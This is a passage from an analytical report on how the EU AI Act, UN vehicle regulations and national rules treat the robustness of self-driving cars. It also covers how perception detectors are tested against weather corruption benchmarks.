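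The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act was the first official document to move resistance to attack from robustness to cybersecurity. The 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds had treated it as part of "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 Commission white paper had put it under robustness and accuracy. Recital 27 of the final Act still counts resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance as technical robustness. A maker who reads only that recital would reasonably think the sticker is a robustness problem.

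### Systems, accuracy and consistency

If snow or stickers make a stop sign unreadable, a car can still get past it safely with a map that shows the sign, even though the map doesn't improve the camera's model. This matters because Article 15 applies to the whole AI system, which includes sensors, databases and backups as well as models.

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15 requires providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. They base this on paragraph 4, which mentions backups, and on paragraph 5, which lists the training data, the model and its inputs as separate targets of attack. Combining the results is hard because the components' failures may be related. For example, if a camera misses 5% of stop signs in snow, the map lacks 2% of them, and the two failures are independent, the car misses 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of signs. But the signs missing from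 the map might be low, temporary ones at roadworks, which ploughs tend to bury. The camera might then miss all of them, and the car would miss 2% of signs. Separate tests of the camera and the map would give the same figures in both cases. Nolte and colleagues recognise that components can depend on each other and recommend that evaluators describe the whole evaluation formally, but they don't provide a method.

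The Act leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider. Since researchers usually measure robustness by how much accuracy a model loses, that choice can decide whether a system looks robust. For example, suppose a hypothetical detector checks 10,000 small sections of camera images, 100 of which show a pedestrian. In dry weather, it finds 98 of the pedestrians and raises 20 false alarms. In heavy rain, it finds only 80 and still raises 20 false alarms.

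| Invented figures | Dry | Heavy rain | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all sections classified correctly | 99.78% | 99.60% | 0.18 points |
| Share of pedestrians found (recall) | 98% | 80% | 18 points |

A provider who reports the first row can claim that rain hardly affects the detector, though it misses ten times as many people in rain. Both rows are valid measures of what researchers call accuracy. Annex IV of the Act offers some protection by requiring technical documentation to give accuracy for specific groups of people as well as overall, which would reveal a detector that works well for adults and badly for children. Nolte and colleagues want the coming standards and Commission guidelines to say how providers should choose a metric, especially one that they will then use to measure robustness.

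The duty to perform consistently throughout the lifecycle is hard to interpret. "Lifecycle" might mean the time a system is in use or the whole period from design to scrapping. The Act uses "lifetime" elsewhere without explaining whether it means the same. Nolte and colleagues suggest that "consistent" could mean low variance, so that a system's accuracy or robustness stays close to its average over time. They add that some variation is unavoidable and that the acceptable amount depends on the context.

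Variance alone would be a poor measure for a car whose software changes every few weeks. A detector that improves from finding 90% of pedestrians to 98% through updates has more variance than one that stays at 90% all year, yet a regulator should have no objection to the improvement. It would be better to set a minimum that every version must meet and limit how much performance may drop with any update, but the Act does neither.

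### The indirect route to vehicle rules

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, high-risk AI must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B covers products that already had their own approval systems, including cars, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery. It includes two laws on cars, Regulation 2018/858 on the approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and Regulation 2019/2144 on their general safety.

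Under Article 2(2), only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. They include the rule that classifies such AI as high-risk and amendments to the product laws, but not Article 15. An authority therefore can't refuse to approve a car, or fine its maker, for breaching Article 15.

Article 109 of the AI Act adds a paragraph to the article of Regulation 2019/2144 under which the Commission writes detailed rules for automated vehicles. When the Commission adopts such rules for AI systems that are safety components, it must now take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. Article 107 makes a matching change to Regulation 2018/858.

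It is unclear how much this obliges the Commission to do. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, several of whom work for the Commission, write that the detailed vehicle rules must be amended to incorporate the Act's requirements. The wording of Article 109 is weaker. It applies when the Commission adopts new rules, and it sets no date for revising existing ones, such as Regulation 2022/1426 on the approval of automated driving systems (ADS), which predates the Act. "Taken into account" also seems to let the Commission adapt a requirement after considering it, or decide that vehicle law already covers it.

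The weakness is clearer in comparison with machinery, which has a deadline for AI requirements while vehicles have none. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B and ordered the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery rules. Those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028 and must also reflect the Act's duties on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. For vehicles, the Omnibus has only a recital, under which the sectoral laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

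However, the duty to take the Act into account has applied since 27 July 2026, so it covers any detailed rules for automated vehicles that the Commission has adopted since then.

The Omnibus also created a way to test cars against requirements that don't yet bind them. The new Article 60a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets member states allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in Section B products to check whether the systems meet Articles 8 to 15. A state that does so must adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and each provider must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. Such tests could show what Article 15 might mean for a car in traffic, but the provider and the authority would first have to choose their own metrics and pass marks, which might differ between countries.

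### Which parts of a car are safety components

Articles 107 and 109 concern only AI systems that are "safety components", so the meaning of that term determines how much of a car's software they affect. Under the Act, a component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. Since the Omnibus, a component fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose, as determined by the provider, is to prevent or reduce such risks.

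The Omnibus also excludes AI that providers use solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, convenience or automation, among other things. But it adds that any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies. Carmakers often describe self-driving as assistance, convenience or automation, so without that addition, one might have argued that its ADS merely automates a tedious task. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) describes the exclusion as covering systems whose failure creates no risk to health and safety.

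The following table applies the amended definition to five uses of AI in a car.

| AI in the car | Is its purpose to reduce risk? | Would its failure endanger people? | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera that checks whether a Level 3 user can take over | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perception and planning in an ADS | Mainly to drive the car | Yes | Yes |
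| Planner whose paths a separate layer checks | Mainly to drive the car | Perhaps not, if the layer catches its mistakes | Unclear |
| Voice control for music | No | No | No |

Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain why the term "safety component" nevertheless fits cars badly. In the EU's laws on machinery and lifts, a safety component is typically something the product could work without, and the Machinery Regulation includes this condition in its definition. For example, a lift could go up and down without its landing-door lock, which is there only to stop people from falling into the shaft. A self-driving car has hardly any parts of that kind. Its localisation, perception, planning and control all affect safety, and the car can't drive without them. The parts it can do without, such as entertainment, mostly don't affect safety.

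The AI Act's definition doesn't contain the machinery condition, and its second alternative covers nearly all of the driving software, so the term is little help to the Commission in deciding where to concentrate. The definition also depends on engineers being able to separate a product into components. In an end-to-end design, one network may do almost all the driving, and "component" hardly describes it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues, who wrote before the Omnibus, call for a clear statement of which AI systems count as safety components, and in which contexts. The amended definition draws a clearer line around convenience features, but it doesn't settle the case of a planner with a separate layer checking it.

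### Dates and standards in December 2026

The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk AI because the standards and the national authorities weren't ready. For stand-alone uses such as hiring or credit scoring, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some of the Act's requirements for Section A products if the law for those products already gives equal protection. This power doesn't affect cars, because the requirements never applied to them directly.

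European standards are supposed to supply the detail that Article 15 lacks. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, the bodies had by then published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The Commission therefore had no robustness standard to cite in the EU's Official Journal, and providers had none they could follow to be presumed compliant with Article 15.

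The most important missing document is prEN 18229-2, a draft standard on accuracy and robustness. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, expects it to become the basic standard for assessing both once the standards bodies adopt it. It will apply to all kinds of AI systems, so it is unlikely to specify how much rain a pedestrian detector must withstand.

The international series ISO/IEC 24029 is narrower in one respect, since it covers only neural networks. Its first part defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. CEN and CENELEC have adopted this part as a European document, but adoption alone creates no presumption of compliance. The document is a technical report that gives an overview of methods, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard. The second part, on mathematical proofs, had not been adopted in Europe when they wrote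 in November 2025. The third, on testing against attacks and distribution shifts, was a draft in 2025. Even a finished version would need European adoption and citation in the Official Journal before it had legal effect under the Act.

Tamponi and colleagues doubt that general standards for robustness can work at all. They propose a common core of terms and principles, with separate standards for each field that list the changes a system is likely to encounter and suitable ways to test for them. The Commission's request to the standards bodies allows for this where relevant. The Omnibus also moves partly in this direction, because it requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with both the Act and the product laws in Annex I, which include the laws on cars. This could lead to a robustness standard for vehicles, though carmakers need joint compliance less than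 makers of medical devices, who must follow both sets of rules.

In the meantime, AESIA has published a guideline on robustness, last revised on 10 December 2025. It isn't binding, and the agency planned to update it after the Omnibus. It advises providers to choose metrics and thresholds, document them and explain how to interpret them, and keep monitoring robustness after sale. A system should also stay accurate on inputs from its intended domain that weren't in its training data.

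AESIA recommends that providers start testing with small changes to known examples. If a model correctly recognises a car in a picture, the provider can require it to recognise the car when the picture is rotated by 5 degrees. In a worked example about software that detects false complaints, the provider takes equal numbers of true and false complaints, randomly changes 5% of the words in each, and checks whether the classification stays the same. AESIA warns that passing such a test doesn't guarantee correct results on other examples, and advises providers to test as extensively as they can. For systems that act on their surroundings, it also describes the reachability test that appears in ISO/IEC's draft. This test is closer to driving, but the guideline's two running examples are the complaints software and a system for promoting employees.

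AESIA follows Recital 75 in advising that a system must be able to interrupt its operation in a controlled way when its provider can't adequately guarantee robustness. Software that sorts complaints can do this by handing them to a clerk, but a car at 100 km/h has to keep perceiving, planning and steering until it has stopped, possibly in the same snow that triggered the stop. Its maker would therefore have to show that the stopping manoeuvre is robust as well.

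## What vehicle approval rules ask for: no unreasonable risk

The EU AI Act leaves the detailed requirements for self-driving cars to vehicle approval rules, and those rules rarely use the word "robust". They require an automated driving system (ADS) to be free of unreasonable risk, which is risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context. On 24 June 2026 a UN forum in Geneva adopted the first worldwide rules based on this requirement. These rules describe in more detail than the Act what a car must cope with, but largely leave the maker to propose how well the car must cope.

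### Two instruments with different dates

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations is part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but countries from other continents also take part. It voted on the same rules twice because it administers two treaties with different members. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement, whose parties accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement took part in the first vote, and all those taking part voted in favour.

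A UN Regulation is binding under the 1958 agreement, while a GTR does not bind carmakers until a country writes it into its own law (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). Transport Canada has asked for comments on using the GTR to develop a Canadian safety standard. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States will almost certainly not turn the GTR into American regulations.

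Reports disagree about when the rules take effect because they concern different instruments. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* said "roughly one month" after adoption, while a UNECE official told the news agency AFP that he expected January 2027. Sandhu and colleagues connect the one-month period with the GTR, counting from the formal notice to the treaty's members. The January date is for Regulation No. 185. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. The Regulation fails if more than one-fifth of them object, meaning at least 13 of the 62. Otherwise it enters into force on the day the period ends, around 30 January 2027, so no authority could yet approve a car under it in December 2026.

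### Ordinary traffic, emergencies and breakdowns

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports the draft's central principle, that an ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". The rules cover Levels 3 to 5 and vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and lorries.

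The UN guidance on the rules, as GlobalAutoRegs summarises it, sorts driving into nominal, critical and failure situations. The EU has used the same three groups since 2022 in its own regulation on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which defines them:

- **Nominal** situations are the reasonably foreseeable, non-critical ones in the operational design domain (ODD). The car ahead brakes, for instance, or a cyclist rides in the lane.
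- **Critical** situations call for emergency action. They include very unlikely events and cases where the system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. The regulation's examples include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles the cameras.
- **Failure** situations start with a broken part. The system has to notice the fault, judge whether it can still drive, and stop the car safely if it can't.

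These groups supply much of what Article 15 of the AI Act lacks. The Act leaves unclear whether heavy rain is an "error, fault or inconsistency", but the EU vehicle regulation lists it by name. The regulation also requires the car to recognise rain, snow, fog, light levels and lane markings, to anticipate leaving its ODD, and to stop when it reaches the ODD's limits. However, the maker defines the ODD, so a maker whose car drives badly in snow can exclude snow and then has to show only that the car recognises snow and stops safely.

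The performance requirements are much vaguer, and Sidley finds no objective, quantitative ones in the draft GTR. It quotes the draft as requiring that the ADS's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" and that, where a collision is unavoidable, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". An examiner could apply the first requirement to a car that runs a red light and hits another. It is harder to apply to a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag and is hit from behind, because people could dispute which vehicle caused the collision.

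The EU regulation comes close to making "unreasonable risk" a measurable limit. It defines the term as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than in a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. At that rate, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, or about 11 million hours a year in total, would cause roughly one death a year. The figure is only indicative, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the result is free of unreasonable risk.

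Overall risk is an average, so a car that drives badly near pedestrians in the rain may still have a low death rate per hour if it seldom rains. This car would fail a stricter requirement in the same regulation, that the ADS be able to drive in "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its ODD. The regulation sets a numerical limit for overall risk but not for this requirement.

The UN rules leave room for the same disagreement. In *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed wording under which a weakness found after sale would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of how often it occurs within the ODD, and how severe the results are, shows such a risk. That is sensible for deciding which faults need urgent action, but as a general test of robustness it would be too forgiving of failures in rare conditions.

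Countries are also still discussing whose safety the rules should cover. In May 2026, Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road users". According to the session report in UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the draft already lists animal behaviour in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviour. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the decision was postponed.

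### More audits than pass marks

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule, sets fixed limits for automated lane keeping, the kind of Level 3 system that drives on motorways. The text on Lexploria sets a minimum distance to the vehicle in front, equal to the car's speed multiplied by a time gap from a table. At 50 km/h the gap is 1.5 seconds, so the car must stay at least 20.8 metres behind. Anyone could detect a breach by measuring the car's speed and following distance. For conditions it doesn't specify, the regulation falls back on what a competent and careful human driver could do. Regulation No. 185 makes that driver the general standard.

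Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, described this approach to the Forum in March 2026. According to the session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after sale. The safety management system is the maker's internal procedures for finding and controlling hazards from design to scrapping, and auditors from inside and outside the company review it. The safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

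Tests still serve as evidence for the safety case. The maker must combine simulation with tests on closed tracks and real roads. It must also show that its simulator is credible, because passing virtual tests is weak evidence if the simulated cyclists are more considerate than real ones. The authority can question the evidence and ask for demonstrations or further tests, but it has no common list of results that every car must achieve.

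There are good reasons not to publish a list of required tests. Makers could tune their systems to it, and a car that drives only in a warehouse district needs different tests from a motorway lorry. But without a list, two competent authorities may reach different decisions on similar evidence. Mutual recognition could then allow a vehicle approved by the more lenient authority to be sold in many other countries.

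The text also has gaps unrelated to this choice. In September 2026 Britain compared the requirements in Regulation No. 185 with the section that tells authorities how to assess them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Britain found requirements with no matching assessment, assessments with no matching requirement, and differences in wording between those that did match. It asked whether countries should align the assessment section with the requirements, simplify it or remove it. Another British paper from that month listed open questions about the "mitigated risk condition" in which a stopped car waits, including how to define it.

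After sale, the maker must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Sandhu and colleagues list collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD among the reportable events. Having to report driving outside the ODD partly offsets the maker's freedom to choose a narrow one. A maker that excludes flooded roads has less to prove before approval, but if one of its cars drives into a flood, as a Waymo car did in April 2026, it must report that the car left its ODD.

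### Who is the competent and careful driver?

A human benchmark is attractive because most people have some idea of what good driving is. The UN's benchmark, a competent and careful driver, is also stricter than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone. The UN's wording therefore seems more demanding than the EU's definition of unreasonable risk, which compares the ADS with manually driven vehicles in general. Under the EU regulation, though, makers should still consider data on competent and careful driving, where such data exist, when they set their acceptance criteria.

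But the UN rules don't describe this driver's reaction time, eyesight or habits. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance, the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), under which the maker would explain how it determines and applies the benchmark, taking national differences into account. The maker could use a reference driver, which is a model of a human whose results the ADS has to match, or behaviours that a good driver would show. A revised text, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, adds that no approach is presumed better and that a maker may combine several. It also cautions that data on driver populations need careful selection and interpretation. A maker that chose its reference driver from a database of crashes, for example, would set a benchmark that is easy to meet.

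Authorities are starting to define the "careful and competent driver" in different ways. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a British consultation paper, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority RDW is considering a definition for lane-keeping systems under which this driver would be skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. British officials have instead adapted the framework that driving examiners already use. The paper also mentions a developer that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or tired, and says this may resemble a careful and competent driver "under some definitions".

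The UN guidance can't impose one of these, because it is meant to explain the rules and give examples without introducing new obligations. The Forum was due to consider a version dated 13 November 2026 at its session that month, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as a possible adoption date. If both dates hold, Regulation No. 185 will be in force for some weeks before its guidance is final.

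### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

The choice of approach can determine whether a car passes. In an example with invented figures, a car with an ADS is approaching a parked van at 50 km/h, the speed limit, when a woman steps out from behind the van 20 metres ahead. The ADS takes 0.8 seconds to start braking, then brakes at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road or 5 on a wet one.

If a vehicle travels at speed *v*, reacts after *r* seconds and brakes at *a*, and the pedestrian is *d* metres away, it reaches her at a speed of

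√(*v*² − 2*a*(*d* − *vr*)),

or stops in time if the number under the root is negative. The ADS hits her at 26 km/h on the dry road and at 37 km/h on the wet one.

Suppose the maker chooses a reference driver who drives at the same 50 km/h, reacts in one second and brakes as hard as the car. This driver hits her at 35 km/h on a dry road and 41 km/h on a wet one. The ADS does better both times, so it passes even though it hits her.

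A critic might object that such a driver is competent but not careful. A careful driver would slow down, say to 40 km/h, because the van could hide a person. With the same reactions, this driver stops after 19 metres in the dry and hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h in the wet. The ADS now fails in both conditions, although only the imaginary driver's assumed approach speed has changed.

A behaviour-based rule directly regulates how a car approaches a possible hazard. When a car passes anything that could hide a pedestrian, the rule might require it to drive slowly enough to stop if someone steps out 20 metres ahead. With its reaction time of 0.8 seconds, this ADS would have to keep to about 45 km/h in the dry and 38 km/h in the wet, so driving at 50 km/h would break the rule.

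The EU's vehicle regulation requires the ADS to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h when something hides a crossing pedestrian from view. The car in the example slows by 24 km/h on a dry road but only 13 km/h on a wet one, and the clause makes no exception for wet roads.

| Yardstick | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|
| Reference driver who keeps to 50 km/h | Pass | Pass |
| Reference driver who slows to 40 km/h | Fail | Fail |
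| Rule: be able to stop within 20 metres | Fail | Fail |
| EU limit: lose at least 20 km/h before impact | Pass | Fail |

The behaviour-based rule is easier to check, because an examiner can do so every time the car passes a parked van. The car can be compared with a reference driver only when someone steps out, which rarely happens on the road and would be dangerous to stage with a real person, so the comparison needs a simulator or a dummy on a track. But behaviour-based rules contain hidden thresholds too. If the rule were based on someone stepping out 5 metres ahead instead of 20, this car would have to pass every parked van at 16 km/h, which would hold up the traffic behind it.

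The EU's limit is the easiest to measure, but a more dangerous car can meet it while a safer one fails. A car that approaches a hidden pedestrian at 60 km/h and hits them at 40 km/h complies because it has slowed by 20 km/h. If the car sensibly approaches at 35 km/h and hits the pedestrian at 20 km/h, it fails because it has slowed by only 15 km/h, even though the pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

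In the first row of the table, rain raises the car's impact speed from 26 to 37 km/h, but the car still passes because rain makes the human driver worse too. Comparing an ADS with a human driver therefore sets a minimum performance that is lower in rain. It doesn't limit how much performance the ADS may lose in bad conditions, as long as the human's performance drops enough too.

For some perturbations, the same benchmark is very strict. A small sticker on a stop sign doesn't fool a careful human driver, and neither does a truck lying on its side across a motorway. An ADS that has to match that driver must handle both, even if neither appears on any list of required tests. Arguably the best feature of the human benchmark is that it covers failures peculiar to machines without anyone having to predict them, though an examiner still has to find them.

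### What the rules say about robustness and AI

When UNECE announced the rules, UN News quoted it as saying that makers must demonstrate "robust design, validation and compliance with traffic rules". That is an aim for the whole development process, and no specific test is attached to it. If Sidley is right that the GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements, it can't contain a measurable requirement for robustness.

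The EU's vehicle regulation defines a "control strategy" as a strategy to ensure "robust and safe operation" in response to particular conditions. Its examples include the road surface, bad weather, failures and the approaching edge of the ODD. The strategy may reduce the top speed, avoid a collision or bring the car to a stop. In this sense, a car is robust if it gives up some performance, such as speed, to protect performance that matters more. This meaning is workable if the maker states that the protected performance is safety.

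The UN rules cover AI only briefly. They don't require or forbid any particular technology, but according to Sandhu and colleagues, they assume that the software doesn't change how it drives in real time by learning in the vehicle. The approved version therefore can't change on its own between updates, although the manufacturer can still replace it with a retrained one.

This assumption doesn't make a learned system easier to examine. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider end-to-end systems. Its paper mentions benefits, such as less dependence on detailed maps, but also lists problems for an authority: limited insight into how the system decides, behaviour that is hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the root cause of a crash. Japan suggested first identifying the issues, then discussing possible special requirements, then drafting amendments. So the rules that come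 into force in January will probably contain nothing specific to end-to-end systems, the design that Tesla and others have adopted.

The Forum also has a working group on AI, which updated its list of terms in May 2026 to add "neural network" and "transformer". The summary of that list, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), mentions a definition of "trustworthiness" but none of "robustness". Even if the full list defines robustness, it is a working document and sets no limit for any car.

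The group's main task is to write a reference document on AI in regulated safety systems. At a June meeting in London, the group narrowed the document's use cases to driving functions. UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* describes the draft as unfinished and requests a longer mandate so that the group can deliver the document by June 2027, about five months after Regulation No. 185 should take effect. Turning the document into a requirement would take further work.

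At the group's October meeting, the Netherlands proposed adding an "AI management system" to the existing audits for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. A manufacturer would have to show that it controls its data, model development, testing and changes. According to the Dutch presentation, one advantage is that authorities would not need AI test procedures for each product or a new approval for each model update. This would suit software that changes every few weeks. It would also extend the reliance on audits to the part of the car where they are least informative, because a company can document its training data perfectly and still produce a detector that misses people in dark raincoats.

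### The EU, Britain, the United States and China

The table compares what the main rules for automated driving require a car to withstand, who decides whether it does, and whether the thresholds are fixed. The British row includes draft principles from a government consultation.

| Rules | What the car must withstand | Who judges | Fixed thresholds for driving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Nominal, critical and failure situations in the ODD | Approval authority, before sale | No |
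| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The same three groups, with examples such as heavy rain and low sun | Approval authority or its technical service, before sale | Some, but the maker may justify others |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Hazards, unexpected events, and road and weather conditions, within the car's design limits | Secretary of State for Transport, as well as type approval | No |
| United States, federal rules | No list for how an ADS drives | Maker before sale, NHTSA afterwards | No |

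#### The EU

The EU's regulation covers fully automated vehicles in three uses: within a predefined area, on a fixed route between two points, and in automated parking. It contains more numbers than any other rule in the table. For example, when the vehicle is travelling at up to 60 km/h, the ADS must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who is crossing at up to 5 km/h.

For a vehicle that cuts into the lane ahead, the regulation gives a formula. The ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed, is longer than a threshold. The published thresholds follow from

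*v*/(2*b*) + *r* + *s*/2,

where *v* is the difference in speed, *b* the braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, *r* the 0.1 seconds before braking starts and *s* the 0.3 seconds it takes to reach full force. At a difference of 50 km/h the threshold is 1.41 seconds, or a gap of almost 20 metres. Cars with standing or unbelted passengers can't brake as hard without injuring them, so their threshold is 3.05 seconds.

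The regulation requires the ADS to meet these limits "independently of environmental conditions". Read literally, this requires robustness with no tolerance. On packed snow, a car may brake at only about 3 metres per second squared. Braking after the cut-in then couldn't meet the limit at any speed, because the rule also allows less time at lower speeds. The manufacturer would have to build a system that anticipates the cut-in, exclude snow from the ODD, or use the clause that allows other parameters. That clause requires the manufacturer to document its own metrics and assumptions, show that they leave no unreasonable risk, and support them with data from cars in use.

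These figures come from the 2022 text of the regulation, which the Commission has since amended. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The duty to take the AI Act into account began to apply four months later. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to adopt UN Regulation No. 185 into its approval system soon.

#### Britain

In Britain, a vehicle that has technical type approval must also pass a "self-driving test" under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires it to be capable of travelling autonomously, safely and legally. The Secretary of State makes this political decision, with particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The June 2026 draft lists ten principles, including responding to hazards proactively, staying in control during unexpected events, and adapting to the road and the weather.

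The Act requires the principles to aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers. The government chose "equal" partly to stay in line with the UN rules. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers, because early British fleets will be too small to provide statistically meaningful results, road safety varies from place to place, and collision figures are available only after a car is authorised.

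Those objections are fair against a target based on crashes, but weaker against thresholds that an authority can check before authorisation, such as a maximum speed past parked vans or a minimum detection rate in heavy rain. The Department for Transport expects that cars that drive carefully and competently will collectively be as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It offers no evidence for this, and the Act's annual monitoring will have to test it.

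#### The United States

The United States co-sponsored the GTR but still relies on makers to certify their own cars and on NHTSA to step in afterwards. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a one-year comment period for an update of its guidance on automated driving. The updated guidance will be voluntary and may include chapters on safety cases, roadworks and what an ADS should be able to do.

A binding American standard would probably look quite different from the GTR, which lets a maker argue that its car is safe enough, as Sidley points out. Federal standards have to be objective, so NHTSA couldn't require the car to match a careful driver. It would have to specify something like the distances and speeds in the EU's regulation.

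#### China

China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China's national regulation was based on the draft GTR, with "additional and more detailed provisions" to fit the Chinese system. The conditions a car has to withstand in China should therefore resemble those on the UN's list. Any fixed thresholds must come from the Chinese additions, because the GTR sets none. China isn't a party to the 1958 agreement, so a European approval under Regulation No. 185 won't count there, and Chinese authorities will judge whether a car is safe enough.

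## Testing perception: corrupted images, hostile inputs and proven bounds

Vehicle approval rules leave manufacturers to propose evidence that a car copes with heavy rain, glare or a strange object on the road. Some of that evidence comes from testing perception separately from the rest of the car, because an examiner can run a detector on thousands of recorded scenes quickly and safely. The examiner can corrupt the recordings and measure how much worse the detector performs, search for the input most likely to fool it, or try to prove that no input within a given limit can change its output.

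### Damaged images and missing laser beams

A corruption benchmark is a set of labelled scenes to which researchers have digitally added effects such as fog, snow, blur or sensor noise. Each effect usually comes in several levels of severity, often five. The cars and pedestrians stay where they were, so the labels remain valid and any fall in the detector's score is due to the added effect.

The usual score is average precision. A detector attaches a confidence to each object it reports, and engineers set a threshold below which the car ignores a report. A high threshold removes false alarms, but it also makes the car ignore some real pedestrians. Average precision summarizes this trade-off between precision and recall across all thresholds as one number from 0 to 100, which researchers average over classes such as cars and people. But a car on the road uses one threshold, and *Weather Adaptive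 Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that average precision doesn't show how many objects the detector misses at that threshold.

An early benchmark for object detection came from Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, who used 15 types of corruption. They reported the share of its clean score that a detector keeps on damaged images. Later studies often report the share it loses:

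relative loss = (*P*(*D*) − *P*(*D′*)) / *P*(*D*),

where *P*(*D*) is again the performance in normal conditions and *P*(*D′*) the performance in changed ones. The result depends on the scenes as well as the detector. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60% of its score on everyday photographs but only 33% on street scenes, which contain many small objects.

*Robustness-Aware 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later set of benchmarks with 27 corruptions, some of which affect lidar or the alignment between sensors. The table shows results on one of these benchmarks, nuScenes-C, from *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The scores are averages over five levels of severity.

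| Detector | Sensors | Clean | Snow | Rain | Fog | Relative loss in snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 41.7 | 5.7 | 25.0 | 32.8 | 86% |
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 59.3 | 55.9 | 56.1 | 43.8 | 6% |
| RoboFusion | Both | 69.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 67.0 | 4% |
| RoboDistill | Cameras | 53.3 | 51.0 | 50.9 | 51.1 | 4% |
| RoboDistill | Both | 70.5 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 2% |

In simulated snow, the camera detector BEVFormer detects almost nothing, while the lidar detector CenterPoint is barely affected. Fog lowers CenterPoint's score by 26%, slightly more than the 21% drop for BEVFormer. The detectors that fuse camera and lidar data lose at most about 4% in any of the three conditions.

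RoboDistill's results may overstate how well it handles unfamiliar corruption, because its developers first trained its image network to restore clean pictures from damaged ones, using the benchmark's own types of corruption. Michaelis and colleagues had asked developers not to do this, since their benchmark was meant to show how a model performs under changes that weren't in its training. On a second dataset, the restoration training raised the fused detector's score in simulated rain from 57 to 87, though part of the gain may come from the ordinary driving images it also used. Training on simulated rain is good engineering, but an authority that wants to know how the detector handles unfamiliar conditions has to test it with some that the maker hasn't used.

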